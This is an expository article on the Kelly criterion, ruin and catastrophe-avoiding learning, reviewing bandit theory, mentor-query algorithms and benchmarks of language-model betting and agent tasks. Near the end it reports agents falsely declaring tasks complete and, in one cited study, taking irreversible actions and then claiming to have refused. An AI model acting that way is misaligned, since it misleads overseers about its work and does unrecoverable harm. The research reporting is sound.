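| 23 | 1,840 | 1,839 | 79% |
| 100 | 8,000 | 5,649 | 37% |
| 500 | 40,000 | 8,851 | 0.7% |

Over equal numbers of trips, the safe route overtakes the direct route at 23 trips. Over equal amounts of time, with 10 steps for a direct trip and 20 for a safe one, it overtakes the direct route only at about 1,900 steps, or 95 safe trips. Either way, an agent that maximises expected reward over a long deployment will not always take the direct route.

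Discounting can undo this by shortening the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9 per trip, an agent that maximises expected reward takes the direct route every time, however long the deployment. The safe route is better only when the factor is above about 0.92.

If the number of trips is known, the best policy is to take the safe route until 11 trips are left and then switch to the direct route, which gives the robot a 10.5% chance of destruction. The direct route adds 9.1 points to the expected reward of the current trip but has a 1% chance of destroying the robot and ending its later earnings, so it is worth taking only when expected future earnings are below 910 points. If the deployment has a fixed length in time instead, the robot should switch about 800 steps before the end, which gives it a 55% chance of destruction.

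Whether this final gamble is a mistake depends on what the reward leaves out. If the robot is worth more than 910 points after its last trip, or if its destruction could hurt people in the crowd, the designer should include those losses in the reward. Replacing the expected value with a growth rate would not supply the missing information.

Rewards that grow with each success cause a different problem, which a longer horizon cannot solve. Suppose each successful direct trip raises the reward for the next one by 2%. The chance of surviving falls by 1% per trip, so the expected reward per trip rises by about 1%. Over any number of trips, always taking the direct route then has a higher expected total than always taking the safe route, even though the robot will almost certainly be destroyed eventually. As with the coin, a few extremely successful runs account for most of the expected value.

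The tutorial also describes a robot that may work in a small town or a big city, with a different chance of being destroyed in each. A single policy chosen for the average of the two may suit neither. A robot that can tell where it is avoids this problem by maximising expected reward separately in each place. Otherwise it has to learn the hazard from experience, as would a robot that maximises long-run growth.

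### Infinite penalties and exploration

A logarithmic objective would keep the robot with growing rewards off the direct route. But it would do so however small the chance of destruction, because any chance of ending with nothing makes the expected logarithm minus infinity.

Buchholz and Schymura (2012), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, describe a similar dilemma in the economics of climate policy. A catastrophe of negligible probability can dominate the evaluation at plausible levels of risk aversion, but when risk aversion is low, the catastrophe stops mattering as its probability goes to zero. They consider both results ethically unacceptable.

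A logarithmic objective can make an agent that learns from samples too reckless at first and too cautious later. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, an agent that tries it 1,000 times in a simulator has about a 90% chance of never seeing ruin, in which case its average log growth doesn't reflect the danger. Once a single trial ends in ruin, the average becomes minus infinity, and no number of later successes can raise it. An agent that considers every possible outcome before acting can't try any unfamiliar action unless it can rule out ruin completely.

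Bandit theorists have found a precise version of this problem. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) studies Nash regret, which compares the best arm's average reward with the geometric mean of the learner's expected rewards across rounds. This penalises a learner for a very low expected reward in any one round, which matters if each round affects a different person. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) instead takes the geometric mean of the average rewards of the arms the learner actually pulled in a single run. It proves that learning is impossible if one arm has an average reward of zero, because trying that arm once makes the geometric mean zero.

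Suppose one arm gives an average reward of 0.8, the other always gives zero, and the learner tries the second arm in one randomly chosen round out of 1,000. The geometric mean of the rewards received is zero, the same as if the learner had pulled the useless arm every time. Taking the expected reward of each round first gives 0.7992 for every round, so the geometric mean is also 0.7992. A logarithmic objective is too strict for a bandit because it scores a zero reward the same as ruin, although a round without reward does no lasting harm.

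Programmers can avoid the infinity by replacing zero with a small positive number, but that number determines how much risk the agent accepts. Suppose an agent with a wealth of 1 can gain 1% or lose everything. If the program counts zero as one millionth, the agent accepts the bet when the chance of ruin is below about 1 in 1,400. If it counts zero as one trillionth, the limit is about 1 in 2,800.

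Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, limit the penalty in another way. They trained a language model to work in teams of agents, and for long trading tasks they used an objective between the Kelly criterion and expected wealth. The model attempts each task 16 times. If attempt $i$ multiplies the starting wealth by $X_i$, its score is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\frac{X_i^{\beta}}{\text{average of } X^{\beta}} - 1\right],$$

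and training makes the choices in attempts with high scores more likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the score approaches the one implied by the Kelly criterion, and at $\beta = 1$ the model maximises expected wealth. Zarov and colleagues chose $\beta = 0.2582$, which keeps every score above −3.87. If 15 attempts break even and the other loses half its money, that attempt scores −0.60. It scores −2.64 if it loses 99%, and −3.87 if it loses everything.

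The limit keeps one ruined attempt from overwhelming the other 15, but it also makes the objective less cautious than Kelly's. On the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the best stake under this objective is about 27% of wealth instead of 20%. A bet that gains 1% or loses everything is also worth taking under this objective whenever the chance of ruin is below about 1 in 390. An agent that took such a bet 1,000 times, with a chance of ruin just below 1 in 390 each time, would have about an 8% chance of surviving.

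## How language-model agents size their bets

Few of the players in Haghani and Dewey's coin experiment had heard of the Kelly criterion, but it appears in language models' training data. In a 2026 betting test, it came up in nearly every model's planning, yet many of the bets that followed bore little relation to it.

### A season of football bets

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) put language models through a simulated 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. Each model started with a bankroll equivalent to £100,000 and had 120 matchdays to grow it. It could bet on a win for either team, on a draw, or on whether a match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals, at odds that real bookmakers had offered. It had match results going back to 1993, player statistics going back to 2008, and a computer without internet access for building its own forecasting programs. After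 each matchday it received the new results. Its reward was the change in the logarithm of its bankroll, which the Kelly criterion maximises on average.

The first release covered three runs per model. These are the results of the later version, with five.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Ruined runs | Log loss minus the market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
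| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. The rules required at least one bet per matchday but allowed bets of a penny, so a model that bet pennies all season would have beaten every average in the table.

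Grady and colleagues also tested simpler strategies and human ones. A statistical model of football scores published in 1997 lost 15.4%, which was less than three of the five language models did. An AI researcher who had never worked on betting lost 4.3%, and a person with two years' experience of football modelling gained 5.1%. That gain is weak evidence of skill, because it came from 39 bets and the modeller's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money on them.

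The last column of the table measures forecasting. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. If the bookmaker takes no cut, a full Kelly bettor's growth rate per bet is

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right],$$

where $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities that the bettor and the market gave to the outcome $x$ that occurred. This is the market's log loss minus the bettor's, and it was negative for all five models. Full Kelly stakes based on Claude Opus 4.6's probabilities would have lost roughly 1.6% per bet, or about 96% of the bankroll over the 202 bets it made in an average run. Its actual loss was much smaller because it staked much less. The real odds made matters worse for everyone, since they included a bookmaker's margin of about 5%.

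### From the formula to the bet

One run of Kimi K2.5 shows that a model can implement the Kelly rule correctly and still not use it to bet. The model wrote a correct function that took a probability, the odds and the bankroll, and returned a quarter of the Kelly stake, which is never more than a quarter of the bankroll. It never called the function. After about fifty malformed commands in a row, it sent one that the betting system accepted, which staked about £114,000, or 98% of its bankroll, on Burnley against Luton. Until then the bankroll had been larger than at the start of the season, but the run ended in ruin.

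In seven of the 25 runs, the model wrote Kelly code but did not use it when betting. In nine, it had no principled way of setting stakes. GPT-5.4 reasoned about Kelly at length but then staked flat percentages, usually between 4% and 8%. The profitable Gemini run used a Kelly formula but calculated its stakes from a fixed bankroll of £200 in the simulation's original units instead of from its current money, so its winnings did not compound.

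Applying the Kelly formula correctly did not help when the probability was wrong. On the first matchday, newly promoted Burnley played the champions, Manchester City. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated Burnley's chance of winning at 40%, while the odds implied 12.5%. Full Kelly on those numbers is 32% of the bankroll. The model staked 7.7%, close to a quarter of that, and lost it along with two smaller bets on the same match. It then worked out that its forecasts relied too heavily on how often home teams win, blended them with the bookmakers' odds, and finished the season close to break-even.

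Such corrections were rare. GLM-5 wrote three accurate critiques of its own forecasts in one run but acted on none of them. Grady and colleagues found that runs that kept adapting lost 11% on average, compared with 70% for those that never adapted. The difference may partly reflect model strength, since stronger models were the ones that adapted, and the most profitable Claude run did not adapt.

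Each run's strategy was also scored against a 52-point list drawn up with professional bettors. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 26.5% of the points, and the experienced human earned 73.1%. When Claude could read the list beforehand, its score rose to 55% and its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%. Giving it more than 30 research papers on betting brought no improvement.

These results cover a single season, which ended before the models' training data did, so the models may have seen the scores. GPT-5.4 wrote in one run that it knew Burnley had lost that opening match 3–0, but it still followed its forecasting program as instructed. Knowing the scores should have improved the models' performance, so it cannot explain their losses.

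### Stakes on a losing slot machine

Football betting requires a forecast, which makes it hard to study bet sizing alone. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, avoided this problem by using a slot machine with fixed odds. Each game started with 100 dollars. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, for an average loss of 10 cents per dollar bet, so not playing kept the most money on average. Only some prompts stated the odds.

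Six language models played a betting game that they could stop whenever they liked. Under one rule they had to bet exactly $10 each time, and under the other they could choose any stake from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games under each rule. With fixed stakes, between 0% and 3.1% of a model's games ended in bankruptcy. With free stakes, the range was 5% to 72%. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate with free stakes but went bankrupt in only 0.4% of its fixed-stake games.

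After a single loss, models that could choose their stakes raised the share of their money they bet by 58% on average. With fixed stakes, the share rose by 10% only because the models had less money left, since 10 dollars is a larger share of 90 than of 100. Both averages count any decrease as zero, so they overstate the typical change. The 58% increase is smaller than in a martingale, which more than doubles the share bet after a loss.

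Models that choose their own stakes can also bet more, so Lee and colleagues ran a further test on LLaMA-3.1-8B in which no bet could exceed 70 dollars. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when every stake was 70 dollars, in 5% when it chose one stake at the start and kept it, and in 85% when it could choose again each round. They infer that the danger lies in the decision that follows a loss, but the test only partly supports this. After losing one 70-dollar bet, a player has 30 dollars left, too little for another. The model usually stopped there when its stakes were fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could choose again. Playing a losing game for longer raises the risk of bankruptcy, whatever the pattern of stakes.

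A second experiment offered a safe exit and three gambles that lose money on average. Asking the models to set a target nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%, and made them choose the most variable gamble more often. Lee and colleagues count this as irrational risk-taking, but it could also be a form of Dubins and Savage's bold play, since the models had a target to reach in an unfavourable game and the most variable gamble had the same expected loss as the least variable one. Bold play does not justify raising the target during play, which the models did in 25% to 37% of games with the target prompt, counting only goals they stated outright.

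Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to describe behaviour that resembles the clinical criteria for gambling disorder, and they do not claim that a model feels craving. The behaviour depended heavily on instructions. Telling the models to maximise their final balance did not reduce the effect of free stakes, but telling them to maximise expected value reduced it in every model that showed it. In two open models, Lee and colleagues also calculated the average difference between the network's internal state in bold and in cautious rounds. Removing this component lowered the share of money bet by about 4 percentage points in one model and 5 in the other.

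All six models were small or inexpensive ones that stronger models have since replaced, so the bankruptcy rates say little about current systems.

### The 2026 World Cup

Newer models have bet on matches that had not yet been played. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four assistants with web search to forecast each of the 104 matches about a day before kick-off. Each assistant could stake up to 100 virtual dollars per match.

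| Bettor | Bets | Average stake | Return on money staked | Bets against the market's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $21 | −18.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $27 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $84 | +3.7% | 14% |
| Grok, Expert Mode | 104 | $61 | +10.3% | 5% |
| $100 on every favourite | 104 | $100 | +10.0% | 0% |

The four assistants agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches. None beat the market on the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, although the best came within 0.002 of it. Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026), in *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, also found an agent that forecast the tournament about as well as the market. The agent searched the news and named the exact score among its three guesses in 23 of 56 matches, the same number as the betting market.

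Three of the four assistants made money, but so did the simple rule of backing every favourite, because favourites won more often that month than their odds implied. Luck alone would typically move the return on 104 such bets by about 7 percentage points. The differences in the table therefore mostly reflect how often each assistant backed favourites.

A Kelly stake depends on the gap between the bettor's probability and the one implied by the odds. Ding and colleagues describe Grok's staking as similar to Kelly's because its stakes rose with its confidence (a correlation of 0.85), but the correlation between its stakes and that gap was only 0.13. Claude tended to stake more on outcomes it considered underpriced, which is closer to Kelly's reasoning, but it lost money because the market's prices were more accurate than its own estimates.

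Ruin was impossible in this test because each match came with a fresh 100 dollars. Agents that trade continuously do risk their capital. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two large groups of them. One traded real cryptocurrency in 3,505 user-funded accounts in February and March 2026. The other ran from June to August, mostly with simulated money. Neither group showed any ability to predict price movements, and the second group lost money, doing worse than comparable retail traders.

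### Forecasts, stakes and slips

An agent can lose money because it forecast badly, staked too much or made an error in placing the bet, and the losses alone don't show which. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the first two causes by changing only the stakes on 58 archived bets from a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events. Betting a flat 10 dollars each time lost 10.7%. Staking in proportion to the forecaster's claimed edge lost 55.5%, because the largest claimed edges were often the worst mistakes. Their own system, which rejected doubtful forecasts and bet a quarter of the Kelly stake on the other 42, gained 15.9%.

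That gain is probably luck. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, and those that passed the filter scored 0.258, both worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% to every question. Smaller stakes slow the losses from forecasts like these, but only not betting stops them. A forecaster worse than the market can improve by giving the market's odds more weight, as the Claude run did after the Burnley match. It can also bet pennies once it finds that it has no edge, as one GPT-5.4 run did.

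Execution errors need a different remedy, because an agent can make them even with perfect forecasts and a perfect staking rule. In the play-money tests of *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), three runs overspent their budget by only about 0.2% because the models added up their planned bets incorrectly. The 98% bet on Burnley was the same kind of error at a ruinous size, and the betting system accepted it because its only limit was the whole bankroll.

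Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a tighter limit in *Prediction Arena*. They gave six models 10,000 real dollars each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days. Their software refused any trade that would put more than 15% of an account into one market, so one accidental order could cost at most 15% of an account. Wang and colleagues report that the models often ignored the risk advice in their prompts, while the software limits held. No account was ruined, but all six lost between 16% and 31%, since a cap on stakes does not improve forecasts.

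### Caution outside betting

Betting games give clear numbers, but those numbers do not transfer well even from one market to another. For the last month of the test, the six models in Prediction Arena also traded on Polymarket, a second prediction market where they could search for their own markets. None lost more than 2.7% there, and one made no trades. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, adding a sentence about setting a target doubled the bankruptcy rate. Such measurements describe a model under particular instructions, so they are poor evidence of a general tendency to take risks that would extend to tasks such as running a server or giving medical advice.

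A bettor can limit the possible loss in advance, but an agent that deletes files or sends messages often can't. How well a model sizes bets in a simulation therefore wouldn't show whether it can recognise an action whose possible loss is unknown and perhaps unlimited. A model that bets badly may be doing so only because the money isn't real.

The execution errors are more likely to carry over to other tasks, because they have little to do with gambling. In eight of the 25 KellyBench runs, the model declared its task complete while the season was still under way. In one run, Kimi K2.5 did so 39 times as its bankroll fell by more than 80%. An agent that wrongly concludes it has finished will stop checking for losses in any job, whatever its risk tolerance.

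## Learning when one error cannot be undone

A bettor can test a forecast with a small stake, but some choices cannot be tested on a small scale. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with an example they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state with high reward, say 1 point per step, and the other to a state with none. The agent cannot leave either state, and it can observe nothing beforehand that tells the actions apart.

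If a coin toss decides which action leads to Heaven and which to Hell, every rule for choosing picks the wrong one half the time. Expected regret grows in proportion to the length of the run, reaching about 500,000 points after a million steps. A third action that keeps the agent where it is would not solve the problem, because an agent that always used it would avoid Hell but never reach Heaven. Better reasoning would not help either, because the agent has no evidence about which action is which. To guarantee low regret, one has to assume that errors are repairable, that the agent knows something about the dangers in advance, or that it can get help.

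### Agents that try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examine strong asymptotic optimality, which sounds like a much more modest goal than low regret. An agent achieves it if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches, with probability one, the best it could still achieve from its present position. An agent in Hell meets this standard because no policy could do better there.

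Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent eventually makes every conceivable event either happen or become inaccessible. Since its own destruction is one such event, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated".

The proof starts from an agent that gives up on some sequence of actions after ten tries. In another environment, identical so far, the eleventh try brings the maximum reward forever. The agent has to approach optimal performance there too, and it can't tell which environment it is in, so it must try again. The same argument applies after every later try. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its destruction is certain.

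The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to stay close to the maximum reward forever, since an agent that had found one would have no reason to explore further. It also depends on the definition of "inaccessible". An event stays accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it, and if at each one it could do so within a fixed number of steps with a probability above some fixed level. By this definition, ruin becomes inaccessible to a gambler who stakes 1 dollar at a time and keeps getting richer, because a player with over 1,000 dollars can't go broke within 1,000 bets. This gambler can still bet, so making ruin inaccessible need not incapacitate an agent. The delivery robot is worse off, because if it never gives up on any possibility, it will keep returning to the direct route until someone destroys it.

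An agent that maximises expected reward can decide to stop exploring. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has a value of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent puts the chance that the action will ever give a reward at 1 in 103 and never tries it again. If the action does start giving rewards, the agent misses half the available reward forever, but it estimates that trying again would lower its expected reward.

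Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. The probability of handing over goes to zero over time, and Mentee's expected future reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would earn from the same position. They tested it on a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But Mentee is not guaranteed to avoid traps when it acts on its own.

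### Multiplying the chances of survival

For a guarantee about catastrophe itself, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proposed a model with $T$ rounds. In each round the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product

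$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t ,$$

which is its chance of getting through all the rounds. It never observes the payoffs, because in practice one sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

Maximising this product is the same as maximising $\sum \ln \mu_t$, which resembles Kelly's sum of logarithms. Kelly's factors can be greater than 1, so later wins can make up for a loss, but a chance of survival is never above 1, so no later round can make up for a dangerous one. Kelly also takes the logarithm of each outcome, which rules out any chance of total loss. Here the logarithm applies to a probability, so a 1 in 10,000 risk lowers the sum by only about 0.0001, and the agent can compare small risks. The product is an ordinary expected value, with a payoff of 1 for surviving to the end and 0 otherwise.

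An agent can have a high average chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step and still be likely to suffer one over a long run. If that chance is 0.9999 at every step, the geometric mean is also 0.9999, but the chance of catastrophe over 10,000 steps is about 63%. The table compares three ways designers might reduce the per-step risk for longer runs.

| Hazard per step in a run of $T$ steps | Survival when $T$ = 10,000 | Survival when $T$ = 1,000,000 |
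|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{T}$ | practically zero | practically zero |
| $1/T$ | 37% | 37% |
| $1/T^{1.5}$ | 99.0% | 99.9% |

In every row the geometric mean approaches 1 as $T$ grows, but only in the last row does the total chance of catastrophe go to zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's chance of surviving the whole run minus the agent's, and require total regret, not just the average per round, to go to zero. This guarantee is useful only if the mentor is almost always safe. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no such mentor.

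### Why a few questions may not be enough

An agent that asks about everything is as safe as its mentor but saves the mentor no work. Plaut and colleagues want the agent to avoid catastrophe while the share of rounds in which it asks goes to zero. They prove that no algorithm can do both in general. For any algorithm whose share of questions goes to zero, there are cases in which catastrophe becomes almost certain as $T$ grows, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

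In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose we divide this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Which action is safe varies unpredictably between sections. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, and about 450,000 of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving them all.

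The agent fails because the mentor's policy has no pattern to learn. The positive result therefore requires the policy to come from a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than $d$ metres" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for a distant obstacle but not for a nearer one. Ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic, relies on the same kind of limit. (If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also be spread out enough that an adversary can't choose them exactly.)

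The agent also has to be able to apply an answer to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation:

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert ,$$

where $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$ and $L$ is a constant. If the agent is in situation $x$ and copies what the mentor did in situation $x'$, the added risk is at most $L$ times the distance between the two. For example, a treatment that is safe for a patient with a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for one with a 3.1 mm spot. If the danger jumps at 3 mm, the distance has to reflect that and place the two cases far apart. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it does need to measure distances between situations.

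### When to ask

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues chooses a policy from the class in each round, giving more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor. It asks the mentor at random, with a small fixed probability, to keep these weights up to date. It also asks before taking an action if it has no record of the mentor taking that action in a similar enough situation.

Updating the weights makes mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. The table shows how the guarantee works when situations differ in only one feature. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, so only the trend is meaningful.

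| Planned rounds | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk | Rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 10% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3% |

A longer run has a lower total risk because an agent that plans one uses a stricter definition of "familiar" from the start and asks more questions in total, although they make up a smaller share of the rounds. Within any one run, the risk still only accumulates.

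### Earning reward without resets

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing useful. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to Markov decision processes in which the agent may be unable to leave some states and is never reset. They compared the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn from the same starting state. Each follows its own path, so if the agent enters Hell and the mentor enters Heaven, the agent's reward is compared with the mentor's reward in Heaven, even if the agent does as well as possible in Hell.

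The construction starts with a standard learning algorithm that receives the mentor's answer after every round, then adapts it to receive answers only when it queries the mentor, which it does at random. Adding the rule about unfamiliar situations makes the algorithm avoid catastrophe, and it then also earns nearly as much as the mentor. If the added risks sum to at most $R$ in every problem with local generalisation, the regret in reward is at most $(T+1)R$.

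The proof splits the regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor and the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the same states. The agent never observes payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe. The guarantee therefore also holds when a harmful departure from the mentor's path counts as one. Such a departure has a total probability of at most $R$ and can lose the agent up to $T$ points, so the loss from reaching worse states is at most $TR$. The loss from acting worse in the same states adds at most another $R$.

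With one feature, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Over a million steps, the agent loses about 32,000 of a possible million points and asks about 32,000 questions. In the Heaven or Hell example, the agent finds its first state unfamiliar, so it asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows. With $n$ features the exponent is $(2n+1)/(2n+2)$, so an agent with ten features would ask about 530,000 questions in a million steps. It would need a run of about $10^{44}$ steps for questions to fall to 1% of the total. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of unfamiliarity, which nobody has, and it learns only by asking. They expect that supplying a set of examples at the start could considerably reduce the number of questions.

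### Hazards with a finite sum

These guarantees cover a run of known length. An agent with no planned end needs a positive chance of surviving forever. Let $h_t$ be the hazard at step $t$, and suppose that every hazard is below one. Then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-h_t) > 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} h_t < \infty .$$

Since $1-h \le e^{-h}$, the chance of survival is at most $e^{-\sum h_t}$, which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, only finitely many hazards can exceed one half. The others satisfy $1-h \ge e^{-1.4h}$, so their product stays above zero.

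A constant hazard fails this condition, and so do some hazards that fall towards zero. If $h_t = 0.01/t$, the sum is infinite and ruin is certain, although half of the agents would still be running after about $10^{30}$ steps. If $h_t = 0.01/t^2$, the sum is 0.016 and 98.4% of agents are never ruined.

A gambler with an edge and a fixed stake meets the condition because the reserve tends to grow. For the player with 3 dollars and the 60% coin, the hazards over all future tosses add up to about 0.35, so 70% of such players are never ruined. An agent that a single error can destroy is not protected by a growing reserve or a divided budget, so it can lower its hazard only by changing what it does.

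Repeating an action safely many times is not enough to show that it will be safe forever. Suppose an agent keeps repeating an action whose chance of causing ruin is constant but unknown, and at first considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $n$ safe repetitions, it should put the chance of ruin on the next one at $1/(n+2)$. These chances fall steadily, but their sum is infinite, so the agent should assign probability 1 to eventual ruin if it never stops. If it instead starts with a 50% belief that the action is perfectly safe, it should expect a 50% chance of surviving forever, entirely because of that initial belief.

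A mentor can warn the agent of a danger so that the agent need not try it. Without a mentor, the agent may still be able to judge danger by similarity to known cases. In the model of Liaw and Plaut, an agent can follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 point per round but can lose any amount, or abstain, which always earns zero. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from there. The agent tries the policy only within a distance of $\ln T$ from that situation, stops wherever it finds harm, and abstains farther away.

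Over a million rounds with $L = 1$, this limits the expected loss from any one trial to about 14 points, which later gains can make up. The average regret per round goes to zero for any fixed distribution of situations. Liaw and Plaut also prove that if the distribution is so heavy-tailed that the average distance from the familiar situation is infinite, an agent that always tries the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is very far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee low regret. They also assume that doing nothing is safe, which is false for a driverless car on a motorway.

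Other researchers limit exploration in advance. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the agent enters only states that nearby measurements have certified as safe, and it stops exploring after a limited number of steps. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent starts with a safe policy and can fall back on it while looking for a better one. Both approaches rely on assumptions about the environment, and the agent cannot risk its own destruction to check them.

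*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents on a bandit that may contain a high-reward arm with a risk of catastrophe. Bayesian agents that wrongly assumed the world was mostly safe kept pulling that arm and had high rates of catastrophe. An infra-Bayesian agent, which plans for the worst case among several probability models, did much better in the same setting. But when only 1% of worlds were risky, its caution gave it substantially higher regret than the Bayesian agents.

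### Tests with robots and language models

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested simulated robots that learn without resets. In one task, a robot arm moved objects around a table and couldn't retrieve any that fell off. As the target positions moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. When a shelf caught the falling objects within the arm's reach, the share was zero, although just as many objects left the table. The shelf therefore made the errors reversible without making the task easier.

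In a simpler navigation task, several algorithms designed for safe or reset-free learning also became trapped. One algorithm, which planned with a learned model of the world, sometimes got trapped while exploring, but its final policy avoided the trap completely. A robot that could not recover from the trap would benefit from that policy only if it learned the policy before getting trapped.

Knowing when to ask is also difficult in practice. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert. The agent had never worked with the expert in training, and it was tested in 19 simulated environments that differed from the training ones. No method was consistently best, and a large gap remained between their results and those of the best possible policy.

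Language models can ask for permission in plain words, but they don't always do so when it matters. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of scenarios meant to differ in one respect, such as whether a file would go to the trash or be permanently deleted. Models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. Some pairs also differed in other ways, so irreversibility may not explain the whole effect.

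All ten models were less likely to stop and ask when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found a worse failure, in which agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

Pochampally also gave three of the models explicit written rules, which they followed almost perfectly, with balanced accuracies between 97.3% and 100%. A developer who knows which actions are irreversible can therefore do much better by listing them than by relying on the model's judgement. For dangers the developer has not foreseen, the agent still has to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar.

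## Where the comparison with financial ruin fails

A gambler can count the money left, bet less when it runs low, and start again after going broke, but a learning agent may not be able to do any of these things. It is also less clear whose ruin matters, because an agent can do permanent harm to other people and keep running, or stop running without harming anyone.

### A reserve that nobody can see

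A player with 3 dollars knows that three losses in a row will end the game, but people who damage an ecosystem don't know how much more damage it can take. LSE's *Risky Business* suggests that the limit might be a certain level of biodiversity loss or ocean acidity. An agent that changes settings on a hospital's computer network may also not know how close the network is to failing.

Suppose damage builds up, and the system collapses at a level that is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100 units. The first unit has a 1% chance of causing the collapse. After 50 harmless units, the next one has a 2% chance, and after 90 it has a 10% chance. If every unit instead carried the same unknown hazard, 50 harmless units would be a good reason to lower the estimate of that hazard. An agent that doesn't know whether damage accumulates can't tell whether a clean record should raise or lower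 its estimate of the risk from the next unit.

A designer can partly solve this problem by setting a limit well below any plausible threshold and treating the distance to that limit as the reserve. In the example, a limit of 5 units leaves a 5% chance of collapse, and the agent gives up whatever it could have gained from further units. This requires someone to measure the damage as it happens. (A mentor who knows the threshold could also warn the agent.)

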